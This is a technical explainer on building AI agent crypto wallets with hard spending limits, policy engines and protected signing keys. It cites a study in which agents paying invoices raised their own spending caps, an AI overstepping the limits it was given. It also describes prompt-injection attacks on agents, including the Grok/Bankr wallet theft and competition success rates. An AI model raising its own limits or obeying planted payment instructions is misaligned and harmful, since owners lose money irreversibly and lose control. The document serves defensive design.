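# Designing a cryptocurrency wallet that an AI agent can operate within limits it cannot change

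## What an agent wallet is and why instructions to the agent are not limits

An agent wallet is a cryptocurrency wallet from which software can pay without a person approving every payment. The software is an agent, in which a language model chooses actions and a program around the model carries them out through tools, including the wallet. The owner is the person or firm whose money the wallet holds and who sets its limits. An agent needs some control over money to be useful as a buyer, but its behaviour depends on the text it reads, and nobody can normally reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Designers therefore look for hard limits, meaning restrictions that code outside the agent enforces and that the agent cannot change or get around by persuasion.

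### Keys, signatures and final payments

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts that many independent computers maintain together. Each ordinary account has an address and a matching private key, which is a large secret number. Software uses the key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature against the address, but nobody can produce it without the key. A transaction is a signed message that instructs the network to do something, such as move five units of a token from one address to another. The network's computers charge a fee, called gas on Ethereum and related networks, to process it. They check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough, but they cannot check who used the key or why, so anyone who gets the key can spend the money.

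A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that the network's computers run whenever a transaction calls it. USDC, the currency used for most agent payments, is a smart contract that is essentially a table of balances with functions for changing them. It is also a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value. USDC's is one US dollar, and its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem it at that price.

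A confirmed payment is normally final because the ledger has nothing like a card company's chargeback. To undo a payment, the network's operators would have to agree to rewrite a record they have already accepted. Circle can freeze USDC at an address, but only before the thief moves it, and freezing the money does not return it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3, lists irreversibility among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. If an agent wallet checks a payment only after sending it, the check can therefore only record the loss.

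### What agents buy

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that pay for data, buy computing time on other people's models, route trading orders and help run corporate treasuries. Owners also use them to pay invoices. Much of the interest is in purchases too small for a card. Data vendors have usually sold monthly subscriptions because single sales were unprofitable, but the transaction fee on a blockchain such as Base, which the exchange Coinbase launched, can be under a cent, according to Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026).

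The best-known protocol for such purchases is x402, named after a long-unused web status code, "402 Payment Required". Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* explains that Coinbase and Cloudflare incubated it and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a study for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs dated 9 September 2026, Hodge (2026) counted about 52.7 million US dollars in 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, or roughly 26 cents each. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, 25.6 million dollars remained, and only between 0.6% and 7.5% of that looked like spending by agents. The test may undercount, since it treats an agent that repeatedly pays one service as an ordinary script. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reported that the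 analytics firm Chainalysis found more than 87% of the x402 transactions it examined on Base were for between 0.0001 and 0.10 dollars.

In an invented example, a small firm keeps 20,000 USDC in its treasury and 1,000 USDC in a separate agent wallet. Its agent makes about 60 small payments a day for data and software, averaging 67 cents each. They total 40 USDC a day, so a full wallet lasts 25 days. The agent also prepares 2,000 USDC a month in payments to three known contractors, which is twice what the agent wallet holds when full. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, grades financial agents from level 0, where the agent only advises, to level 3, where it manages money with no human oversight of individual transactions. The firm wants something close to level 1, where the agent makes pre-approved kinds of payment within strict limits and a human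 handles the exceptions.

### One payment from tool call to confirmation

Suppose the agent needs a company record that a data vendor sells for 0.50 USDC over x402.

1. The agent's software requests the record, and the vendor's server returns the 402 code with a price and an address to pay. The model then produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the recipient, the amount and the token.
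2. The wallet software turns the tool call into the exact message to sign. The policy engine, a program that holds the owner's rules, compares the request with them and allows it, refuses it or holds it for a human.
3. If the engine allows the request, the signer computes the signature. The signer is the component that holds the private key, and where it runs is a design question of its own.
4. The agent's software repeats its request to the vendor with the signed authorisation attached. A facilitator, a service that settles x402 payments, verifies the signature and broadcasts the transaction, which means sending it out to the network. The facilitator also pays the network fee. In an ordinary transfer the wallet does the broadcasting and pays the fee itself.
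5. The network's computers check the signature and the balance and write the payment into the ledger. This is the confirmation, and the vendor releases the record.

The owner's wishes can affect the payment only at step 2. The facilitator and the network both check that the signature is valid, but a foolish or fraudulent payment can also carry a valid signature. Hodge points out that x402 has no review between signing and broadcast, so the owner has to put any hold or confirmation step before the signature.

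### Three ways to lose the money

Suppose the firm skips the policy engine and instead writes "never spend more than 100 USDC" in the agent's prompt, the standing text that the model receives with its tasks. This instruction doesn't specify whether 100 USDC is the limit for one payment, for a day or in total. Its larger weakness is that it works only through the model, whose next action also depends on other text.

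The agent may simply make a mistake. The USDC contract counts in millionths, so 0.50 USDC appears in a transaction as 500,000, and three extra zeros turn a 50-cent purchase into one of 500 USDC. If a vendor's server times out after a payment has gone through, the agent may pay again. To obey a daily limit stated in its instructions, the model would need to keep a correct running total over 60 payments, probably across several sessions, and language models do this poorly. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget. Those budgets were for model usage, not wallets, so the catalogue is evidence that agents track budgets poorly, but it doesn't show how often payments go wrong.

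Someone else may manipulate the agent through the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The firm's agent reads web pages, invoices and vendors' responses, and anybody who can write in them can plant an instruction. The owner's instruction and the planted one both reach the model as text. Developers train models to give the owner's text priority, but that priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep trying until the model follows the planted instruction.

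An agent can also exceed what its owner authorised without an attacker or an arithmetic error. A model trained to finish tasks may treat a limit as an obstacle. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) asked agents on a commercial wallet platform only to pay invoices. Nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending cap in at least one of 20 runs. The cap was a setting on the provider's service, which is a stronger limit than an instruction in a prompt, but it was not a hard limit because the agent could change it.

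### How often injected text works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a large prompt injection competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as shopping, health care and finance in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. The attacker controlled one piece of what the agent read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini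 2.5 Pro.

The participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as the real-world frequency of attacks. However, the test is too lenient for a wallet in one respect, because a thief who has already received an irreversible payment does not need the agent to conceal it.

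Developers have since released more resistant models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark, on which 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, as did 2.0% of attackers who had 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

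Some tests have found no successful attacks. Anthropic reported zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also notes OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reported 0 successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These results make it hard to claim that any hidden sentence will hijack a current model. But the success rate depends heavily on the attacker's effort, and Gray Swan's participants, who were competing for prize money, could read the agent's response and rewrite the attack.

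Even a low success rate adds up over many attacks. The firm's agent reads about 1,800 vendor responses a month. If one in a hundred carried an attack (an invented proportion) and each attack had a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be about 3.5% in a month and about a third over a year. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which probably overstates the risk a little. For 15 attempts on Opus 5, independence would predict a 3.0% chance of at least one success, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Without a hard limit, one successful attack can cost the firm the whole 1,000 USDC.

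### The same rule in the signer's path

Allen and colleagues expect defences inside the model to be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and they call for defences in the system around it. For the firm, this means moving the 100 USDC rule into the policy engine, but someone must first decide exactly what the rule limits. Suppose it limits spending to 100 USDC a day. If *S* is the total the signer has already signed for today and *a* is the amount of the new request, the engine passes the request on only when *S* + *a* ≤ 100.

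The engine keeps *S* in its own storage and receives the request as a few fields. It does not interpret invoices or web pages, so instructions planted in them cannot change how it applies the rule. It rejects a request for 500 USDC whether the request came from a misplaced zero, an attacker or a model exceeding its task. This guarantee holds only if the signer accepts requests from the engine alone and the agent cannot edit the rule or reset *S*.

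*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without a fixed-rule check between the tool call and its execution. Where the policy permitted some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Uchibeke works for the company behind the specification that the check implements, the bank was simulated, and the attackers wrote to the agent directly instead of hiding text in what it read. However, the data are public, and the check allowed 25,370 payments, so it did not prevent forbidden ones simply by refusing everything.

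A smaller trial shows the same division between behaviour and enforcement. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked a customer-support agent for a 1,200-dollar refund, although the limit for the role was 500 dollars. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, the agent issued no refund above 500 dollars. Only one attempt in the second group ran into the limit, so most of the difference came from how the agents behaved rather than from the block.

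*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested wallets directly with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku, in only 20 episodes. Both models ignored a spoofed invoice, but both proposed a deposit into a fraudulent bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains. The deposit was blocked by an allowlist, which limits the agent to listed recipients, contracts or functions. In a scripted version of the same attack, two language-model checkers let the deposit through, which is a reason to be wary of using a second model as the guard.

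Enforcing a budget means refusing some purchases. In the experiments of *APEX* (2026), a budget check before settlement cut total spending by 27.3%, and only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the check blocked whatever exceeded the budget. Enforcement also doesn't stop harmful payments that the policy allows. In Uchibeke's study, the 25,370 payments that passed the check were all responses to messages from people trying to extract money, and they passed because the recipient and the amount were within policy. The firm's rule is looser because it has no list of recipients, so an attacker in full control of the agent could still send up to 100 USDC a day to any address.

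## Which capabilities the agent holds and which stay with the human

A wallet can make a payment, add a recipient, change a limit or give out its key. Each of these kinds of action is a capability, and the firm has to decide which ones the agent holds. A daily cap, for example, limits the firm's losses only if the agent cannot raise it. The agent can use some capabilities alone and others only after the owner confirms. The rest stay with the owner, who uses them through a terminal, an interface that only the owner can operate, such as a separate console login, a phone app or a hardware wallet.

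### Five tests for each capability

Five questions decide where a capability belongs:

1. What is the worst loss from one use?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Can a rule describe the permitted cases completely?
4. How often does the agent's work require it?
5. Does it widen the agent's own authority?

The worst loss matters more than the average one, because an attacker who controls the agent will choose the action that causes the largest loss. The loss from changing a setting includes any loss the change makes possible. Raising the firm's cap from 100 to 1,000 USDC a day moves no money, but the next payment can then empty the agent wallet. The owner can restore the cap in seconds but cannot reverse payments made in the meantime. A copied key is worse, because the owner cannot delete a thief's copy and has to move the money to a new wallet.

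A rule fully describes the permitted cases if code can decide every case from the fields of the request. Code can check "at most 5 USDC, to one of these twelve addresses" this way, but not "pay genuine invoices", because nothing in the request shows whether a contractor did the work. The owner should judge such payments rather than the agent, because planted text can sway the agent.

Frequency matters because each confirmation takes some of the owner's time. If each one takes 20 seconds, the owner would spend 20 minutes a day, or ten hours a month, confirming the firm's 60 daily purchases, which total about 40 USDC a day. Confirming three contractor payments a month takes a few minutes and covers 2,000 USDC.

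The owner keeps any capability that widens the agent's authority, whatever the answers to the other questions. An agent that can raise its cap or switch off the policy can make every other kind of payment in two steps, by first loosening the limit and then paying. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents do take such steps.

| Capability | Worst loss from one use | Can anyone undo it? | Does a rule cover every case? | How often? | Wider authority? | Who holds it |
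|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read balances, get quotes, simulate a transaction | No money | Nothing to undo | Yes | Constantly | No | Agent alone |
| Make a small payment to an approved recipient | The cap per payment | No | Yes | Many times a day | No | Agent alone |
| Lower a cap, remove a recipient, freeze the wallet | Usually late payments | Yes, the owner can | Yes | Rarely | No | Agent alone |
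| Make a large payment | The amount, up to the balance | No | No | A few times a month | No | Agent proposes, owner confirms |
| Pay a new recipient for the first time | The amount | No | No | A few times a month | No, if the approval covers one payment | Agent proposes, owner confirms |
| Raise a cap, add funds, unfreeze the wallet | Up to the whole balance | The setting, but not the spending | No | Rarely | Yes | Owner only |
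| Add a recipient | Whatever the caps let through until the owner notices | The setting, but not the spending | No | Rarely | Yes | Owner only |
| Export or recover the key, add a signer | Everything, including later deposits | Not once someone has used or copied the key | No | Almost never | Yes | Owner only |
| Replace the contract code, switch the policy off | Everything | The setting, but not the spending | No | Almost never | Yes | Owner only |

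Simulating a transaction means running it on a copy of the ledger to see its effects without sending it. Adding a signer gives another key power over the wallet. Only a wallet that is itself a smart contract has contract code to replace. A token approval is a standing permission for another address to take tokens from the wallet. It should be treated like adding a recipient, because the other address can use the permission later without further authorization.

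Paying a new recipient once and adding that recipient to the approved list are separate capabilities. If one confirmation did both, an attacker could get the owner to approve a 10-cent purchase and then collect the full daily cap every day.

### The agent may tighten its limits but not loosen them

The agent may lower a cap, remove a recipient or freeze the wallet to stop all outgoing payments, but it may not reverse any of these steps. A needless freeze delays purchases until the owner reviews it, while lifting a freeze by mistake can lose money permanently. An agent under an attacker's influence may also conclude that the danger has passed, so the agent's assessment is no basis for lifting a freeze.

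A policy change counts as tightening only if the new policy allows no sequence of payments that the current one refuses. Replacing a cap of 100 USDC a day with one of 600 USDC a week fails this test, because it lowers the daily average to about 86 USDC but allows 600 USDC in a single day. Swapping one approved recipient for another also fails, because it lets money go somewhere new. Comparing two arbitrary policies is difficult, so it is safer to give the agent a few commands that can only narrow the policy, such as lowering a cap or deleting an approved recipient, than a general editing command with a check attached.

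Freezing the wallet can also do harm. An attacker could plant text that leads the agent to freeze it and interrupt the firm's work. The firm can tolerate a day without new data. The risk is greater for an agent that tops up the collateral on a crypto loan, because the lending contract may sell the collateral if a top-up is late. That wallet's owner could exempt payments to the loan from the freeze.

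### How existing products divide authority

Coinbase introduced Agent Controls on 11 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). These limits apply to Coinbase for Agents, a service launched in June that lets a customer's AI agent trade on the exchange. The Paypers explains that the limits run on Coinbase's servers and that the customer changes them in the app or on the website after logging in with a password and a second factor. The agent can tell the customer where the settings are but cannot change them.

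Storing a limit on a provider's server does not help if the agent can change it there. Coinbase uses a separate login to divide the agent's capabilities from the customer's, which works only if the agent has no access to that login. A customer who lets an agent operate a browser already logged in to Coinbase may give it the capabilities meant to stay with the customer.

Agent Controls limit the size of each trade and the volume in 24 hours. They can also stop the agent after a loss, and then only the customer can restart trading. A trade over the 24-hour limit is blocked instead of waiting for approval. At release, customers could not yet use the controls to choose between crypto, shares and derivatives. The Paypers also notes that Coinbase leaves the risk of an agent's transactions with the customer.

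The division at the June launch was less detailed. Coinbase let the agent work either in an isolated portfolio or in the customer's main account, promised to provide exact rules later, and compared the arrangement to giving someone a gift card. The comparison fits only the isolated portfolio, where the agent can lose no more than the customer put in.

Cloudflare announced a similar division on 4 August 2026. Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes an Account Wallet for the human, who can add funds, withdraw them and delegate spending, and a Virtual Wallet for each agent. The owner can give a Virtual Wallet an allowance, a list of approved recipients and a maximum transaction size. An agent or employee who reaches the limit can ask an authorised human for an override, and the human can raise the limit or add funds once. Adding funds once is safer because it allows one exception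 without changing the standing limit.

These descriptions are of a planned product. According to documentation that Cloudflare (2026) updated on 19 August, the only feature available was reserving a name, called a handle, which could not yet send, receive or hold money. On 30 September, Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* that the Monetization Gateway, Cloudflare's related system for charging agents, was in closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers.

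The planned controls also have gaps. Fortune (2026) described them as optional, so an owner who skips them delegates far more than the table would allow. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) pointed out that they limit single payments but leave the application to control sequences of payments. An agent could therefore make forty payments of 5 USDC under a check that would block a single payment of 200 USDC. An allowance limits the total, but it does not detect when an agent has bought the same record forty times.

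Wirex's Navoka, an agent with its own bank account, card and stablecoin wallet, most closely matches the three groups in the table. According to a Wirex press release (2026), the agent cannot change the user's rules, payments outside those rules wait for the user's approval, and the user can freeze the card. Navoka was invitation-only when Wirex announced it on 12 November.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works and similarly sorts the ways of connecting agents to blockchains into five patterns: read-only analytics, simulation and intent generation, delegated execution, autonomous signing, and multi-agent workflows. The first four run roughly from least to most authority. Each pattern describes a whole system, but one wallet can combine several. The firm's agent reads prices, drafts contractor payments for the owner and makes small purchases under delegated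 authority, and it doesn't need to hold the private key for any of this. Algithami notes that a private key, unlike the access keys of ordinary web services, does not carry a restricted set of permissions. Autonomous signing without outside limits therefore gives the agent every capability in the table.

### How much the agent should do alone

Products differ most on whether the owner must approve ordinary payments. Visa CLI, an experimental agent wallet, asks the owner before every payment by default and does not let the agent raise its own limit, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. Papper argues against constant approval. An agent is useful because it can try dozens or hundreds of services and pick the best one, but it often gives up when it has to call a human for each registration and payment. If a trial costs a few cents, a budget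 of 10 dollars covers many trials and worries the owner much less than one of 1,000 dollars. In Papper's view, a low cap gives the agent more freedom because the owner no longer has to watch it.

The opposing argument starts from the damage one irreversible mistake can do. Algithami warns that a manipulated agent could drain a wallet before any human could intervene. More speed and more authority make this worse. Consumers also seem cautious. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 63% would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it complete and submit an application. Respondents distinguished between reading and acting, although their willingness is not evidence about safety.

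Each argument is sound for different rows of the table. Papper's examples are payments of a few cents, while the fear of a drained wallet concerns large payments and wider authority. The disagreement is over frequent work that no rule fully describes. Trading is the clearest case, because every trade differs in price and timing, and the price may move before the owner answers a request. Coinbase therefore limits the size of trades and lets the agent decide which ones to make, so the customer accepts the risk of bad trades up to that size. The firm's data purchases are easier to govern, because a list of vendors and a price ceiling describe nearly all of them.

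### Grok's wallet and the authority of a public post

A loss in May 2026 shows what can happen when nobody has divided a wallet's capabilities. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people publicly on the social network X. Bankr is a service that carries out transfers and trades from plain-language orders, including orders on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so it created one for Grok.

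Bankless reported that the wallet had already paid out about 4 ETH, Ethereum's currency, after a stranger prompted Grok to hand it over. The ETH came from trading fees on a token called DRB. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok. The wallet went on to collect more than $600,000 in fees, and it was unclear what X's team would do with them.

On 4 May 2026 Bankr's bot reported sending 3 billion DRB from the wallet to an attacker's address. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* recounts that the attacker had got Grok to post a public reply containing a transfer order addressed to the bot. No one stole a key. CryptoSlate put the loss at roughly 155,000 to 200,000 dollars, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gave both about 150,000 and nearly 174,000. The outlets that counted the tokens agree on the number, so the dollar figures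 probably differ because of the token prices used.

Bankr's founder said that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet, and that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. Bankr said it did not hold the keys, although its software turned posts into signed transfers. Grok wrote posts in reply to strangers, so anyone who could get it to repeat a sentence could order a payment, while nobody was acting as an owner who sets limits.

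Checking the author of the post would not have helped. The order did come from Grok's account, but that did not show that anyone responsible for the money wanted the payment. A wallet should take orders only from the owner's terminal, and requests only through the agent's wallet tool, where the policy engine checks them. It should treat everything else, including emails, web pages, public posts and the agent's own replies to other people, as information.

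The other failure concerned a unique membership token that gave its holder wider transfer privileges within Bankr. BeInCrypto reported that the attacker sent the token to Grok's wallet as a gift, while CryptoSlate reported that the attacker found it there before the theft. In the first account, an outsider widened the wallet's authority without asking anyone; in the second, the wallet already had transfer powers that no responsible owner appears to have chosen. Either way, Bankr should have required an action by the owner to widen the wallet's authority, but instead tied that authority to holding a token that strangers could send.

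Bankr's old block on Grok's replies might have stopped the theft, but the developers left it out when they rewrote their agent. In the table's terms, the omission switched off part of the wallet's policy without an owner's decision. Bankr has since added a stronger block and a setting that stops replies on X from triggering transactions. Its founder said that the attacker had returned 80% of the money. BeInCrypto reported that a group of DRB holders disputed Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained his personal details.

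Two of the rules in the table would each have held up this transfer, because it was large and was a first payment to a new recipient. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists a default limit of 500 dollars per transaction and per 24 hours, about 0.3% of CryptoSlate's lower estimate of the loss. The list of permitted recipients is off by default, so the default settings still let an attacker send up to 500 dollars a day to any address. A transaction has to satisfy the restrictions on both the wallet and the individual access key, so a key's settings can only narrow what the wallet allows. Bankr tells owners who suspect a theft to pause the wallet, replace the key and review recent transactions before they unpause it.

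### The fourteen Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its wallets. Bitcoinist (2026) reported that Bankr halted transactions and promised to reimburse the losses. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from one wallet. No one had confirmed the total, though three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000.

The cause is in dispute. Yu Xian, who founded the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign of another login to his Bankr account, and Bitcoinist took this to suggest that the attacker had obtained private keys some other way. Bankr's advice to create new wallets on a clean device and look for malware is also consistent with the theft of private keys, but would be sensible in either case.

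The two explanations call for different remedies. If the attacker gave orders through the bot, limits on recipients and amounts could have reduced the losses. If the attacker stole the keys, limits enforced only by Bankr's software would not have helped, because a thief with a key can sign transactions without that software.

### The firm's division

The firm can apply the table by listing the vendors its agent normally uses and letting the agent pay any of them up to 5 USDC at a time, within the existing cap of 100 USDC a day. The average purchase is 67 cents, so these rules cover nearly all of the roughly 1,800 purchases a month. An attacker who takes over the agent can still waste up to 100 USDC a day, but only on listed vendors, and can profit only by being one of those vendors or working with one.

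The agent prepares the three monthly contractor payments from the invoices, and the owner confirms each one and pays it from the treasury, which the agent cannot spend from. If the agent also finds four new vendors a month (an invented figure), the owner confirms seven payments a month instead of about 1,800. After approving a first purchase from a new vendor, the owner decides separately whether to add the vendor's address to the approved list. If an invoice in a known contractor's name gives a new payment address, that address counts as a new recipient, because the list contains addresses and the contractor's name doesn't prove who controls the new one.

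Only the owner refills the agent wallet. At 100 USDC a day, an attacker working with a listed vendor would need ten days to empty a full wallet, and the unusually early refill request would alert the owner. An automatic refill from the treasury would remove that warning and let the theft continue for up to 210 days.

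## Keeping the signing key out of the agent's reach

The firm's caps, vendor list and owner-only refills work only if the policy engine checks every request before the signer signs it. An agent that has read the private key can bypass both with a few lines of standard signing code and send the whole 1,000 USDC to any address in one payment. The policy engine would have no record of the payment because it never received a request.

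If a key leaks, the owner has to move the money, because a new key comes with a new address. Solana's *Production best practices* explains this for Solana, and the same is true of ordinary Ethereum accounts. One leak can also expose many accounts, since most wallets derive all their keys from a single recovery phrase, usually a list of 12 or 24 words.

An agent may come across a key without looking for one. Developers have put keys in configuration files, command arguments and environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Ledger Insights' *MoonPay opensources wallet standard for AI agents with help from PayPal, Ethereum* describes how keys can pass from there into logs or the text the model reads. Once the model has read a key, an attacker only needs to plant an instruction telling the model to repeat it.

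Owners have four main ways to hold the key. In the table, a wholly compromised agent is one whose every action an attacker chooses.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the owner must trust | What a wholly compromised agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a file or environment variable | Any message | Any signature, and the key itself | The agent and every program under the same system account | Empty every account the key controls, from any machine, now or later |
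| Local signer under another system account | A payment request | A signature or a refusal | The signing program, the operating system and the machine's administrator | Make any payment the policy allows, or take the key if it gains administrator rights |
| Remote signer in a secure enclave | A payment request and a credential | A signature or a refusal | The provider's code and the hardware's maker | Make any payment the policy allows |
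| Key split among several parties | A payment request, which enough parties must accept | One ordinary signature or a refusal | Enough of the parties not to collude or fall to the same attack | Make any payment the other parties' policies allow |

### A key the agent can read

MetaMask Agent Wallet is a command-line wallet with two modes. In "bring your own wallet" mode, according to MetaMask's *Architecture*, the owner supplies a recovery phrase through an environment variable and can encrypt the stored copy with a password. If the agent's commands run with the same environment, the agent can print the phrase. MetaMask's spending policies apply only to the other mode, the server wallet, so an owner who chooses local control of the key gives up those policies. elizaOS, a framework for building agents, has the same exposure. Its *Platform secure store* says that wallet keys may still be in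 elizaOS's configuration and sets out a plan for a host program to sign for the agents.

Encrypting the key doesn't help if the agent also holds the means to decrypt it. The Open Wallet Standard, which the crypto payments company MoonPay released on 23 March 2026, has this weakness. MoonPay (2026) announced it as a way for agents to sign transactions "without ever exposing a private key". The reference code, in Open Wallet Standard's *key_ops.rs*, gives an agent access in four steps:

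1. The owner enters a passphrase, and the software decrypts the wallet's secret, which may be a recovery phrase.
2. The software generates a random token for the agent and encrypts a second copy of the secret under that token.
3. It saves this copy in a key file, along with the wallets the token may use, the policies that apply and an optional expiry date.
4. When the agent presents the token and asks for a signature, the software checks the expiry date, the wallet and the policies. Only then does it decrypt the secret and sign.

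The checks run in the right order, but the token alone can decrypt the stored copy of the secret. An agent that can read the key file can therefore skip the checks, decrypt the secret with its own code and sign anything. One test in the reference code recovers the full twelve-word phrase from the stored copy using only the token. Even if the policy permits payments only on Base, the phrase gives access to the wallet's money on every other chain. This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from an observed theft. The later *ows-core 1.4.0*, from the Open Wallet Standard, keeps the same key file and stores it by default in the user's home directory.

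Ledger Insights reports that the signing code also runs in the same process as the agent's code. The software locks the key in memory so that the system does not write it to disk, and wipes it after signing. However, according to the specification, compromised process memory is "not fully mitigated in the current in-process model". The standard suggests running the signer separately but does not require it.

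MoonPay's claim therefore holds for the text the model sees but not for a hostile program running under the same account. Ledger Insights calls the design a genuine improvement on current practice, and the design does keep keys out of prompts and logs. But the firm could not rely on it to enforce the daily cap, because the reference code passes the policy engine a daily total of zero with every request. A rule that used this figure would never trigger when the agent reached 100 USDC.

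### A signer under another system account

A program running under one operating system account normally cannot read another account's private files or memory unless it has administrator rights. The owner can therefore create a separate account for the signer and the policy engine, and store the key, the rules and the day's running total there. The agent runs under its own account and can only send a payment request through a local channel and receive a signature or a refusal. NCC Group's *State of the art of private key security in blockchain ops* recommends a similar structure, in which the signing module is a service in its own hardened environment with as few privileges as possible.

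A separate process without a separate user account protects much less. In the command-line wallet of WDK, a toolkit for building wallets, a background program called a daemon signs transactions. After the owner unlocks the wallet with a passphrase, the daemon keeps the secret in memory. According to WDK's *Security Model*, any program running under the same user can then request signed transactions without the passphrase. The daemon does not require a second confirmation. WDK's tools include instructions for an agent to preview and confirm a payment, but a compromised agent can skip these steps by contacting the daemon directly.

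WDK recommends running the signing daemon in a dedicated account without administrator rights, where the owner runs no unrelated tools. The daemon accepts connections only from the account that runs it, so an agent in a different account can't connect to it directly. The owner needs a small go-between program in the daemon's account that receives the agent's requests and forwards only those the policy allows. If it forwarded every request, the agent could spend the money without having the key.

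The daemon locks the wallet again after five minutes by default, even if the wallet is in use. This suits a person supervising a short session. The firm's agent makes 60 payments a day, or one every 24 minutes if evenly spaced, so the owner would have to unlock the wallet for nearly every purchase. WDK lets the owner switch the timer off but warns against doing so for convenience. If an agent works all day, the policy has to protect the wallet instead of the timer.

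The rules need the same protection as the key. According to Ekubo's *Security and privacy*, its local wallet requires the owner to authenticate through the operating system before any change that can widen signing authority. An agent with administrator rights could defeat all of these local measures by reading the signer's memory or replacing the signer. Coding agents are a particular risk because owners often let them install software. A flaw in the operating system could also give an agent administrator rights. Moving the signer to another machine removes this weakness because the signer and the agent no longer share an operating system.

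### A remote signer in a secure enclave

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and from the computer's administrator. Coinbase runs its signer in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version. According to Coinbase's *Security*, the enclave has no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for anyone to log in. The system therefore keeps the encrypted keys outside the enclave, which decrypts a key only when it has to sign.

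Isolation alone would not stop a provider from loading a different program that prints the keys. Attestation addresses this by checking which code the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, and signs a statement containing it. A separate key service checks the statement and lets the enclave decrypt the wallets' keys only if the fingerprint is the expected one. Polygon describes such a check for its own wallets, which also use Nitro.

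Someone still has to decide which fingerprint to expect. *Provable hardware wallets* points out that attestation proves a particular program ran, so outsiders need the source code to know what the program does. An owner who can't inspect it must trust the provider's description of the program. The owner must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves with attacks named Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. These attacks do not show that Nitro is vulnerable, because it isolates programs differently, but they show that an enclave can leak secrets without its code detecting the leak. Ethereum IPTF, which writes guidance for institutions, advises against enclaves where a key's safety must not depend on a particular hardware vendor or cloud operator.

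Coinbase Agentic Wallets, launched on 11 February 2026, use this arrangement. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) states that private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and never enter the agent's prompt, and that the owner can cap spending per session and per transaction. It also calls the wallets non-custodial, which usually means the provider cannot move the customer's money. Here that depends on the enclave isolating the keys from Coinbase's own systems. AWS says it does, but AWS helped to build the service and is not an independent auditor.

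Some accounts of Coinbase's wallets describe split keys instead of enclaves, probably because the design changed. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* explains that the first version of the company's wallet service used multi-party computation to split the key, and that the second version decrypts and uses whole keys inside an enclave.

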